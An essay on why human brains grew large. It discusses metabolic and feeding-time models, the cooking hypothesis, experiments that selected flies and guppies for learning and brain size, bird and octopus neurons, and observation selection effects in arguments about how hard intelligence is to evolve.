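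The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains* describes a sample of 141 people, 27 chimpanzees, 8 bonobos, 10 gorillas and 11 orangutans. After adjustment for body size and activity, humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. By Herculano-Houzel's rule, a human's 86 billion neurons need 336 kcal a day more than an orangutan's 30 billion. The extra energy humans use could cover that without any reduction in the gut.

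Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, confirmed that humans are unusual in how much energy they use. They compared each species' energy use with the amount expected for a mammal of its size, body composition and climate, and allowed for how closely the species are related. Other primates used about as much energy as expected, but people in several small-scale societies used exceptionally large amounts, both at rest and in activity. Yegian and colleagues think other primates have to choose between using a lot of energy at rest and being very active, and that humans somehow came to do both.

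But a faster metabolism requires more food, and these measurements don't explain how human ancestors obtained the extra food.

Human ancestors may have needed less extra food if they saved energy elsewhere. Kuzawa and colleagues found that a child's body grows most slowly at the age when the brain uses the most glucose, and that growth speeds up as the brain's demand falls. This supports the idea that children grow slowly partly because their brains leave less energy for the rest of the body. The long childhood that Shulman sees as time for learning may therefore have begun as a way to save energy. Researchers at Duke University have also proposed that a change in metabolism sent more fuel to the brain and less to the muscles, according to Scientific American.

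Mothers face the greatest difficulty because they feed the brain while it grows. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the *maternal energy hypothesis*, that the energy a mother can provide early in her offspring's life limits how large its brain can grow. According to the paper, this is well supported for apes and humans, though no single hypothesis works for all mammals. Ape mothers get no help and can raise only one offspring every five to eight years. Karin Isler, who worked on the study of 100 mammals, argues in Medical Xpress (2011) that shared care let humans have both huge brains and more frequent births. Her group's account also includes walking upright, which uses less energy than climbing, and good food all year round, such as tubers and meat.

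### How long an ape would have to eat

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated whether an ape could support a human brain on an ape's diet. The model has three parts:

1. A body of $M$ kilograms needs $70M^{0.75}$ kcal a day at rest. This is Kleiber's law, a standard rule for mammals.
2. A brain with $N$ billion neurons needs another $6N$ kcal.
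3. A primate takes in $25.4M^{0.526}$ kcal for each hour it spends feeding. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel fitted this curve to 11 species, from marmosets to gorillas.

Leaving out a small correction for the brain's own mass, the hours of feeding required per day are

$$H = \frac{70M^{0.75} + 6N}{25.4M^{0.526}}$$

Large animals must feed for longer because the body's energy needs rise faster with size than hourly energy intake does. Even without counting the brain's needs, a primate that ate for ten hours a day could weigh at most about 313 kilograms. Small primates take in so little energy per hour that extra neurons lengthen their feeding time much more. An extra billion neurons would add about 35 minutes to a marmoset's daily feeding time, but only about one minute to a gorilla's.

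The table applies the formula to some real and imaginary cases.

| Animal | Body mass (kg) | Neurons (billions) | Energy needed (kcal a day) | Intake (kcal an hour) | Hours of feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 38 | 35 | 1,280 | 172 | 7.4 |
| Gorilla | 125 | 33 | 2,810 | 321 | 8.8 |
| Gorilla with a human number of neurons | 125 | 86 | 3,130 | 321 | 9.7 |
| Ape of human size with an orangutan's neurons | 70 | 30 | 1,870 | 237 | 7.9 |
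| Human on an ape's diet | 70 | 86 | 2,210 | 237 | 9.3 |

Great apes rarely feed for more than about eight hours a day. Gorillas average nearly eight and occasionally reach ten. They make up feeding time lost to rain by resting less, which suggests that they have little feeding time to spare. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that the earliest hominins could have lived like apes, but that on raw food *Homo erectus* would have needed to feed for more than eight hours a day and later species for more than nine. They think cooking solved the problem, because cooked food is quicker to chew and yields more energy.

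Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated the model's hourly intake by dividing each species' energy needs, taken from Kleiber's law, by the hours it spends feeding. They did not measure how fast apes can eat. The model was therefore almost bound to give roughly the right feeding times for real apes, though the researchers found this remarkable. The curve also doesn't show that an ape feeding for eight hours couldn't eat faster if it had to.

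Leaving out physical activity also overstates the feeding time the brain requires. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) gives energy use during moderate activity as 1.55 times the resting rate. If every animal uses energy at that higher rate, the hourly intake inferred from feeding times rises by the same factor. The hours needed to feed the body don't change, but those needed for the brain fall by about a third, which lowers the human total from 9.3 hours to 8.6.

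The assumption that each neuron uses a fixed amount of energy is uncertain for extinct species too. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* estimates that blood flow to hominin brains rose as volume to the power 1.41. A brain three times as large would then have received 4.7 times as much blood, so each gram probably used more energy. If so, the model overestimates how much energy the smaller early brains used relative to ours.

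In National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, Isler raised a different objection. Females of the other great apes are smaller than women, so the evidence for the supposed conflict between a large body and a large brain comes mainly from the gorilla. Gorillas eat many leaves, and it takes longer to get the same energy from leaves than from the foods other apes eat. Their long feeding hours may therefore reflect a poor diet rather than a limit on all large primates.

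Cornélio and colleagues rebuilt the model with an hourly intake that doesn't depend on body size. In their version, a 110-kilogram gorilla that lost 10 kilograms could support about 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion, provided it still ate as much per hour. If its intake fell with body size, as in the original model, it could support only about 43 billion.

Their comparison with living people is more persuasive. They cite hunter-gatherers who forage for three to five hours a day and obtain 2,140 to 3,000 kcal, or roughly 430 to 1,000 kcal an hour. The original formula allows a human-sized ape only 237 kcal an hour. The comparison shows that human foraging can yield far more than the model's limit. It can't show that early humans managed without fire, because these people also cook, and time spent foraging isn't the same as time spent eating.

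### Was it cooking?

The dates of early fire use are a problem for the cooking hypothesis. Cornélio and colleagues reviewed the evidence for controlled fire and found that the earliest strong evidence comes from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, about 790,000 years ago. Burned bones and ash from South African caves are 1.0 to 1.2 million years old, but their connection with human activity is unclear. Evidence becomes common only in the last 400,000 years. By Gingerich's dates, brains had already gone through one growth phase between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago. Cooking fits much better with his second phase, which began about 700,000 years ago.

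Small outdoor fires leave few lasting traces, so people may have cooked long before the first clear hearth, but the lack of traces isn't evidence that they did. Other ways of improving food are better documented for the earlier period. Hominins were eating meat more than two million years ago, and cuting and pounding meat and tubers with stone tools makes them easier to chew. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* proposes that people let microbes partly digest their food. This needs no fire, but it would be even harder to detect than cooking.

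Researchers also dispute how much energy cooking adds. Rachel Carmody and colleagues reported in 2011 that mice gained more from cooked meat and tubers than from raw. Cornélio and colleagues repeated the meat part of the experiment, feeding mice raw or roasted beef for four days. They found similar changes in weight, although the mice on roasted beef ate more. Roasting may have removed some of the fat. But body weight over four days is a crude measure, and they didn't test tubers. Their conclusion that cooking was neither necessary nor sufficient for larger brains is fair for the first phase of growth, but too strong for the second.

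Richard Wrangham, who developed the cooking hypothesis, doubts that raw meat, marrow and fish could have provided enough energy without fire. He also told National Geographic that researchers still need to measure how quickly primates digest such food.

### Could most animals have afforded larger brains?

The feeding model's figures imply that an ape of human size with a human brain would need to eat for about an hour and 25 minutes longer each day than one with an orangutan's brain. It wouldn't need the extra time if its food yielded 18% more energy per hour of eating. Needing that much more time is a serious disadvantage for an animal already short of feeding time, but many animals eat far richer food than apes do. The energy needs of a large brain therefore couldn't have made large brains impossible in general.

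There is good evidence that scarce food can limit brain size. Orangutans on Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller brains than those on Sumatra. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* describes two groups of rodents whose mountain populations have smaller brains than their lowland relatives. Among primates, species with better diets tend to have larger brains for their size, according to *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007). The causation in primates could run in either direction, since a cleverer animal may be better at finding good food.

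The larger the share of an animal's energy its brain already uses, the more a slightly larger brain raises its total energy needs. A 300-gram rat uses about 28 kcal a day at rest, and its brain accounts for about 4% of that. A rat with 10% more neurons would therefore need 0.4% more energy. The same change would raise an adult human's resting needs by about 2%, and a five-year-old's by nearly 7%. If slightly larger brains were rarely worthwhile for rats, the benefit must have been small too. Premise 4 of the scaling argument therefore requires that extra neurons bring little benefit, in addition to using a lot of energy.

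In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik put more weight on the drawbacks of a large brain. They suggest that if being cleverer helps almost every primate, differences in brain size may mostly reflect which species can avoid the drawbacks. But the benefits may vary a great deal, since an animal that lives on grass has less use for skill in getting food than one that must dig up tubers or hunt. *A model for brain life history evolution* presents a mathematical model in which selection favours a large brain when getting food depends steeply on skill, the environment is difficult, and the necessary skills take the brain a lot of energy to maintain. The model produces human-sized brains without any social competition or cumulative culture.

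Meat-eating mammals are the clearest sign that a rich diet isn't enough for a large brain to evolve. The lineages of cats and dogs have eaten meat for tens of millions of years without evolving brains close to ours in size. Hominins also seem to have improved their diet well before their brains grew much. They were butchering animals by about 2.5 million years ago, half a million years before Gingerich's first phase of brain growth. Meat may have been too rare at first to make a difference, or hominins may have been able to feed a larger brain for some time before they had enough use for one.

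## When learning pays better than instinct

Learning is worthwhile only if an animal could not have been born knowing the answer. Branwen argues that genes can often build in the answer, because he sees intelligence as a search through many small programs for ones that work. He thinks a more intelligent brain simply searches more of them for longer. The program it finds for any single problem is usually small enough for natural selection to write into the genes, if the problem stays the same for long enough.

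Instinct covers only solutions that are short and stay useful. Genes can produce a dislike of bitter food, but they can't contain a map of a particular forest. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, mentions that Clark's nutcrackers, a kind of crow, can memorise several thousand places where they hid food. No nutcracker could inherit this knowledge, because each bird chooses its own hiding places.

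### How often the right answer changes

The biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that change can favour learning or work against it, depending on when it happens, so the common description of learning as an adaptation to a changing world is too simple. Change between generations favours learning because it makes inherited answers unreliable, but change within a lifetime makes learned answers unreliable too, which favours ignoring experience.

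Suppose an animal eats 100 meals in its life and can choose between two fruits, one worth 1 unit of food and the other worth half a unit. An animal with a fixed preference always eats the same fruit. A learner tries both fruits equally often for its first 10 meals, which earns it 7.5 units, and then eats the better one for the remaining 90. Its larger brain uses 5.5 units over its lifetime, leaving it with 92 units.

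| Which fruit is better | Fixed preference | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| The same one in every generation | 100 | 92 |
| Random in each generation, but constant within a life | 71 | 92 |
| Random at every meal | 75 | 69.5 |

The 71 is the geometric mean of 100 and 50, the square root of 100 × 50. Numbers of descendants multiply from one generation to the next, so a bad generation does more harm than an ordinary average would reflect.

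With these numbers, learning is better once the inherited preference is wrong in more than about 12% of generations. If the animal lived for only 20 meals and its brain used proportionally less, the threshold would rise to about 29%, because the animal would spend half its life trying things out. This supports Branwen's point that short-lived animals have less use for learning.

Most animals face all three situations at once. The smell of a predator may stay the same for a million years while the location of food changes every season. Natural selection should produce instincts for some problems and learning for others. A general learner has an advantage only if enough problems are of the kind in the middle row.

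### Learning that turns into instinct

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could help an instinct evolve. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan tested the idea in a 1987 computer simulation. Each of their 1,000 simulated animals had 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million combinations of settings was useful. Each switch had its own gene, which fixed it in the right position, fixed it in the wrong one, or left it open. In the first generation, about half the switches were open, and the rest were split evenly between right and wrong.

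Each animal could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches, stopping if it found the right combination. Animals that found it sooner tended to have more offspring, up to 20 times as many as an animal that never found it.

Without learning, an animal with 19 correct switches did no better than one with none, so selection could not have favored a partly correct combination. With learning, an animal with 9 correct switches and 11 open ones had a 39% chance of finding the combination within its lifetime, while one with 10 correct and 10 open had a 62% chance. Because each additional correct gene made success more likely, correct genes spread and wrong ones almost disappeared.

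Inherited settings replaced only part of the learning. An animal with three open switches finds the combination after about 8 tries, so it has more than 99% as many offspring as one born with every switch correct. Selection against the last open switches was therefore weak. It would have been stronger if each try had used energy or risked injury.

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) notes that in models that came after Hinton and Nowlan's and made more general assumptions, learning speeds up evolution only under restricted conditions. Hinton and Nowlan had chosen a problem in which partial solutions were worthless. When partial solutions help, selection can improve an instinct step by step without learning. Learning may then slow evolution, because animals with poor instincts can make up for them by learning and leave as many offspring as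 the rest.

### Flies bred to learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, created something like the middle row of the table in a laboratory. Each generation, they offered flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. For the first three hours, one jelly contained bitter quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid between three and six hours later on the fruit that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which fruit to avoid contributed more offspring. They switched the bitter fruit each generation so that no fixed preference could work for long.

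There were eight such populations, with 150 adults in each, and eight control populations that were never exposed to quinine. From about generation 15, the selected flies were clearly better than the controls at avoiding the right fruit. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 better learning gave the selected flies a 15% reproductive advantage under these conditions.

The selected flies learned to change their preference after 45 minutes of exposure to quinine, whereas control flies needed 135 to 225 minutes. With enough exposure the controls learned just as well, but they forgot within two hours, while the selected flies still remembered after three. The selected flies also learned better with apple and tomato. According to Kawecki, they were also better in later tests at associating a smell with violent shaking, so selection on one narrow task had improved a fairly general ability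 to learn from bad experiences.

Kawecki considers two possible reasons why flies hadn't already evolved better learning if they can do so this quickly. Wild flies might lack the necessary genetic variation, or better learning might usually do more harm than good. The experiment is strong evidence against a general lack of variation, although he notes that a separate attempt to breed flies that learned better from shaking failed.

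There is also direct evidence that better learning has drawbacks. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, put 10 eggs from each population in a tube with 10 eggs from a standard laboratory strain. Larvae from the selected and control populations survived equally well when yeast was plentiful, but the selected larvae did worse when it was scarce. Crossing the selected populations with one another made no difference, so inbreeding was not the cause. In a further experiment, Mery made flies learn something new every day for over three weeks. The selected flies gradually came to produce fewer offspring than similar flies that had nothing to learn.

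Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies selected for learning lived 15% shorter lives than controls. They also found that flies other researchers had bred for long life learned almost 40% less well early in life than ordinary flies. Finding the trade-off in both directions makes it less likely to be an accident of one set of populations.

The drawbacks may be smaller in other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) found no difference in lifespan or fertility between parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly and ordinary ones. But the fast learners' descendants gradually returned to normal after the selective breeding stopped, which suggests that learning quickly still had some small disadvantage.

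Mery also tested the first row of the table, where instinct should work better than learning. He favoured the same fruit in every generation, but learning still improved. The flies had started with a mild preference for orange (about 58% of their eggs), so their instincts were not yet right and learning could still help. Where pineapple was always the better choice, flies that had the chance to learn also evolved a stronger inborn preference for pineapple than flies without that chance. This supports Baldwin's idea in living animals, but Mery reports that learning could also slow the evolution of instinct.

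These results show that an existing ability to learn can improve within a few dozen generations, and that a population may not evolve such an improvement even when it could. They don't show how hard it was for learning to evolve in the first place, because the control flies could already learn.

### Longer childhoods and larger brains

The drawbacks are greater if an animal has to put off breeding while it learns. For Shulman's small mammal, which has a 50% chance of dying every three months, lengthening childhood from three months to thirty leaves 1 in 512 of the animals that would otherwise have lived to use what they learned. (His own figure of 1,024 counts from birth.)

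We can also ask how long such an animal should spend learning. Suppose the value of what it has learned by age $t$ is proportional to $t^a$, where $a$ is less than 1 if later lessons add less than early ones. If half the young die in every period of length $h$, the expected benefit is

$$t^a \times 2^{-t/h}$$

which is highest at

$$t = \frac{ah}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,ah$$

The best length of childhood is proportional to $h$. With $a = 0.5$, it is about two months for Shulman's small mammal. If half of all human children survived to age 20, which is not far from estimates for hunter-gatherers, the best length for humans would be about 14 years. So the same way of learning could favour a childhood of weeks in one species and many years in another, even if their brains were equally well designed.

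The formula overstates the disadvantage for many real animals. A rat keeps learning after it starts to breed, and parents can protect their young. Learning may also reduce the risk of dying, which would partly offset the disadvantage of a longer childhood.

Shulman also told Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that doubling the human brain would raise its share of the body's energy use from 20% to 40%. That is true only if the rest of the body uses a quarter less energy. If the rest used as much as before, the body's total needs would rise by 20% and the brain's share would be one third.

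To estimate the benefit, he multiplied eight standard deviations of brain size by 0.25, the correlation between brain size and test scores, and got a gain of two standard deviations in ability. If a standard deviation is 10% of average brain size, doubling brain size is an increase of ten standard deviations by simple addition, or seven if each 10% increase compounds. The gain in ability is then between 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations, so his figure is reasonable as arithmetic.

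Shulman's last step is less clear, because he says that the average return in income is "only one or two percent" without saying for how large a difference in ability. If he meant per IQ point, a gain of two standard deviations, or 30 points, would raise income by 35% to 81%. If he meant per standard deviation, the same gain would raise it by only 2% to 4%. Labour economists usually find that earnings rise by about 10% to 20% per standard deviation of test scores, or roughly 1% per IQ point. At those rates, the return on a doubled brain would exceed the 20% increase in energy needs, which is the opposite of what Shulman was arguing.

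I don't think either result tells us much about evolution. Income is a poor substitute for the number of surviving children. The correlation between brain size and test scores may also partly reflect health or upbringing, and we can't check the extrapolation because nobody has a brain twice the normal size. The slow growth of brains in the fossil record is better evidence for Shulman's conclusion that the advantages and disadvantages of larger brains nearly balanced.

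He gives another reason why selection might not favour intelligence more strongly. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and selection removes them faster the more they affect survival. If resistance to malaria saves more lives than slightly better hunting, mutations that weaken resistance will disappear sooner than mutations that slightly impair the brain.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

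In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend an experiment in which they selected guppies directly for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed at least twice before dissecting the parents. They then kept the offspring of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* reports that there were three separate sets of 75 pairs and that roughly the top and bottom quarters supplied the next generation.

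*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference in relative brain size between the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6% after four generations. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports 15.4% after five, along with an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons. So most of the extra brain tissue seems to have come with extra neurons.

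Large-brained females did better in a learning test that required telling numbers apart. *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports that large-brained males were better at learning how to reach a female. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females also survived better among predators. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer young in their first brood.

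Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the number test showed better learning, but Kotrschal and colleagues stand by their interpretation. Other results are mixed, and brain size did not predict how well females handled a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. A larger brain therefore seems to help guppies with some kinds of learning, but these results don't show that it makes them more intelligent in general.

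If half of the 15.4% difference came from growth in the large-brained lines, their brains grew by about 1.5% per generation. If ape brains could keep growing at that rate, they would triple in about 75 generations, or less than 2,000 years with generations of 25 years.

There are good reasons not to expect this. The difference between the lines grew by 9 percentage points in the first two generations and by only about 6 in the next three. The slowdown may not be real, because these figures come from different papers, but the flies' learning also levelled off after about 20 generations, probably because the populations had used up much of their genetic variation. Selection on the guppies was also extremely strong. Breeding from the top quarter of pairs gave parents whose brains averaged nearly one standard deviation above the mean, some 6,000 times the average selection that the growth of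 hominin brains required. And the fish were fed six days a week, so a brain that used more energy did them less harm than it might in a stream.

The rapid response shows that guppies already had heritable variation in brain size, so their brains had not stayed small for lack of a rare mutation. This supports premise 4 of the scaling argument for small increases. Tripling brain size, however, could require new mutations, a wider birth canal, a longer childhood or a different diet, and a population might need several of these before further growth became worthwhile. Selecting for an increase of a few per cent would not reveal such obstacles.

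National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the expensive-tissue hypothesis. She was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice. Mice would better test the path from small mammals to humans, partly because rodents add neurons less efficiently. If the rodent neuron-scaling rule also holds within a species, a 15% heavier mouse brain would have only about 9% more neurons.

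## Intelligence in birds and octopuses, and the bias in our own case

The breeding experiments on flies and guppies lasted a few dozen generations at most. Biologists can see what selection does to brains over hundreds of millions of years by looking at animals that evolved intelligence separately from us. Karpathy suggested to Patel that one could count how many times intelligence had evolved. Birds and octopuses are the best cases to count, because their lineages separated from ours so long ago.

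### What the animals can do

Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Biologists later found that wild crows of her species bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have adapted a habit instead of inventing a solution. Experimenters have also reported that corvids, the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies, can use one tool to get another, reason about causes, control their impulses and recognise themselves in a mirror (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022, *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*).

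They also seem to plan. In one experiment, ravens learned to open a box with a stone. When the experimenters later offered them several objects with no box in sight, the ravens usually took the stone and used it when the box came back, which in one version was the next day. Choosing the stone may not require foresight, since it had already earned them food. But *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens were on a par with apes in both physical and social tasks.

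The best-known case among parrots is Alex, an African grey who could count and identify objects, according to Quanta Magazine. According to *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, even pigeons can tell numbers apart and make transitive inferences (working out that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C).

Much of the evidence for intelligence in octopuses comes from watching them escape from tanks, unscrew jars and carry shells as shields. In one controlled test, in 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let octopuses watch a trained octopus attack a ball of one colour and ignore another. The observers then usually attacked the same colour, which was surprising in an animal that lives mostly alone. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than a rat, although most of them are in its arms.

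Most octopuses live for only a year or two, yet they learn well, which counts against the argument that short-lived animals have little use for learning. Perhaps a soft-bodied hunter that eats many kinds of prey benefits from learning within weeks.

### More neurons in less space

Corvid and parrot brains weigh about 10 to 20 grams, against 400 for a chimpanzee's. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues applied Herculano-Houzel's method of counting nuclei to the brains of 28 bird species. They report that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Corvids and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the *pallium*, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new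 meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) gives the example of the macaw, which has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, though its brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

Ströckens and colleagues counted neurons in one half of the forebrain of four birds from each of six species. Doubling their figures gives over 600 million pallial neurons for crows and rooks, about 400 million for ostriches, and under 200 million for pigeons and chickens. A crow has about twice as many pallial neurons as a capybara has neurons in its cortex, and more than half as many as a capuchin has in its cortex.

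They included the ostrich because it has the largest brain of any bird but no reputation for cleverness. Its pallium weighs over three times as much as a crow's. If the total number of pallial neurons determined a bird's cleverness, crows should have clearly more than ostriches, but only the rooks had significantly more. The difference was larger in two *associative* areas, which have little or no direct contact with the senses or the muscles. The corvids had twice as many neurons there, as the researchers had predicted. This supports the idea that the number of neurons in particular areas matters more than the total. However, ostriches may also seem dull partly because so few people have given them puzzles to solve.

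In songbirds and parrots, the mass of the pallium rises almost in proportion to its number of neurons. Among mammals, only primates are known to follow a similar rule. Herculano-Houzel thinks birds achieve this by keeping most neurons small and connected to their neighbours, while a few grow large enough to make long connections. Neuroanatomists had assumed that neurons must get larger as brains do, because they have to reach further. Primates and birds seem to have avoided this increase independently, so the change in early primates that allowed large numbers of neurons was probably not very improbable.

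Another possible explanation, raised as a question by researchers at Vanderbilt University, is that small neurons were the original arrangement and mammals departed from it. If so, birds kept small neurons and primates returned to them.

### Flight and energy

Birds may have evolved brains densely packed with neurons because they need to be light enough to fly. *Bird brains* and University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* both favour this explanation. Consistent with this, the flightless ostrich has a much lower neuron density than crows. But chickens hardly fly and also have densely packed neurons, so neuron density doesn't simply follow how much a bird flies today.

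Flight could also explain why no crow evolved a much larger brain. Crows have about 150 million neurons per gram of pallium. If that density stayed the same in a brain far bigger than any living songbird's, a pallium with the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex would weigh a little over 100 grams, compared with 1.2 kilograms for the human cortex. A crow weighs about half a kilogram, so the enlarged pallium would weigh a fifth as much as the whole bird does now. A large flightless bird could easily carry an extra 100 grams, but ostriches did not evolve a brain like this, so escaping the weight limit isn't enough to make a bird intelligent.

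Extra neurons also need less energy in at least one bird, the pigeon, than in mammals (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022, *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*). According to Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, the researchers injected 10 pigeons with a radioactive substance similar to glucose, followed it through the brain with a scanner, and calculated how much glucose each gram of tissue used. They then divided that amount by the number of neurons per gram in the 2016 counts to get the glucose used per neuron.

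The researchers expected small neurons to use less energy, but they thought the difference was too big for size alone to explain. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) mentions the birds' higher body temperature as one possible factor. Herculano-Houzel, who was not involved, thought the result followed from the difference in neuron density. If a gram of bird brain uses about the same energy as a gram of mammal brain but contains three times as many neurons, each bird neuron must use about a third as much.

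Mammal brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, so at a third of that rate a brain with 86 billion neurons would need about 170 kilocalories a day instead of 516. Nobody has measured the rate in crows or parrots. But pigeons have neurons that use this little energy, and their brains are still small. The energy each neuron uses therefore can't be the only thing that keeps brains small, and premise 4 of the scaling argument also requires that extra neurons bring little benefit to most birds.

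### Whether the circuits evolved twice

Crows would be weaker evidence that intelligence evolved twice if they had inherited the brain circuits for it from the ancestor they share with mammals, which lived about 320 million years ago. Neuroanatomists have argued about this since the 1960s, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Birds have no layered neocortex, so early researchers assumed that most bird behaviour was reflex. Harvey Karten then mapped the connections in the *dorsal ventricular ridge*, a large mass of neurons in the bird forebrain, and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, so he concluded that they had evolved separately.

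Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question again. Two combined the earlier approaches by recording which genes are active in individual cells, in both embryos and adults. In the first, Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked neurons in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were very similar in birds and mammals, as Karten had found, but they formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions, as Puelles would have expected.

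The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. The groups share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons. Outside the hippocampal regions, which deal with memory and navigation, the excitatory neurons that pass signals on have diverged. In chickens, neurons in two separate brain regions also came to use similar genes late in development, so a neuron's adult character doesn't always depend on where it started.

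The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. It found that the enhancer patterns of inhibitory neurons and supporting cells are very similar in birds and mammals. The two groups therefore probably evolved their circuits separately, using cell types partly inherited from a common ancestor.

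The experts still disagree. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, thinks the new results show that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thinks they are closer to Karten's view. García-Moreno thinks both men were right. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* explains that researchers still dispute how many basic divisions the pallium has and which ones correspond across vertebrates, which is part of the problem.

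Either answer is a problem for premise 1, which holds that a general learning brain was especially hard to evolve. If both groups inherited their circuits, a general learning brain may have existed by 320 million years ago, which is too early for the order of difficulty that premise 1 requires. If the circuits evolved separately, they arose at least twice from an ancestor without them, so they were probably not very hard to evolve from that starting point.

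### What the octopus's ancestor already had

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses is much older, living at least 560 million years ago according to Shulman and Bostrom. It was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms and nematodes also descend from it. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. The general layout of an octopus brain has nothing in common with ours, so whatever the two lineages share must be on a smaller scale, in the neurons and the genes that build them.

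Traits that evolve separately can still depend heavily on shared genes. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, but both use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and the gene *PAX6* helps control the development of both. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans already had opsins and *PAX6*, but nothing like a modern eye. Similarly, it may have had some obscure genetic or cellular mechanism that later made large brains possible. Nobody knows whether it did, and such a mechanism might have been easy or very hard to evolve.

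### Why human intelligence is weak evidence about itself

Some people argue that intelligence can't be very hard to produce if blind evolution could produce it in humans. Shulman and Bostrom test this argument against two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, such brains require so much luck that they evolve on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. We can't tell from human intelligence alone which case we are in, because of an observation selection effect: in both cases, we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

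In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Sonar evolved on Earth, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. The same inference fails for intelligence, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard it is to evolve.

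How far this bias reaches depends on how we should reason about our own existence. Philosophers have two leading proposals:

- The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. The class might be all humans, or all intelligent beings that evolved.
- The *self-indication assumption*, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set aside, adds that you should favour possibilities in which more observers exist.

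Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand do, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and know the rules. You first estimate the chance of heads without knowing your room number, and then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

| Chance that the coin landed heads | Before you learn your room | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
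|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | 50% | 99% |
| With self-indication | 1% | 50% |

With self-sampling alone, your existence is no evidence about the coin, because somebody would exist either way. Learning that your room is one of the first ten is strong evidence for heads, since everybody is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. With self-indication, you start by favouring tails 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then exactly cancels that preference.

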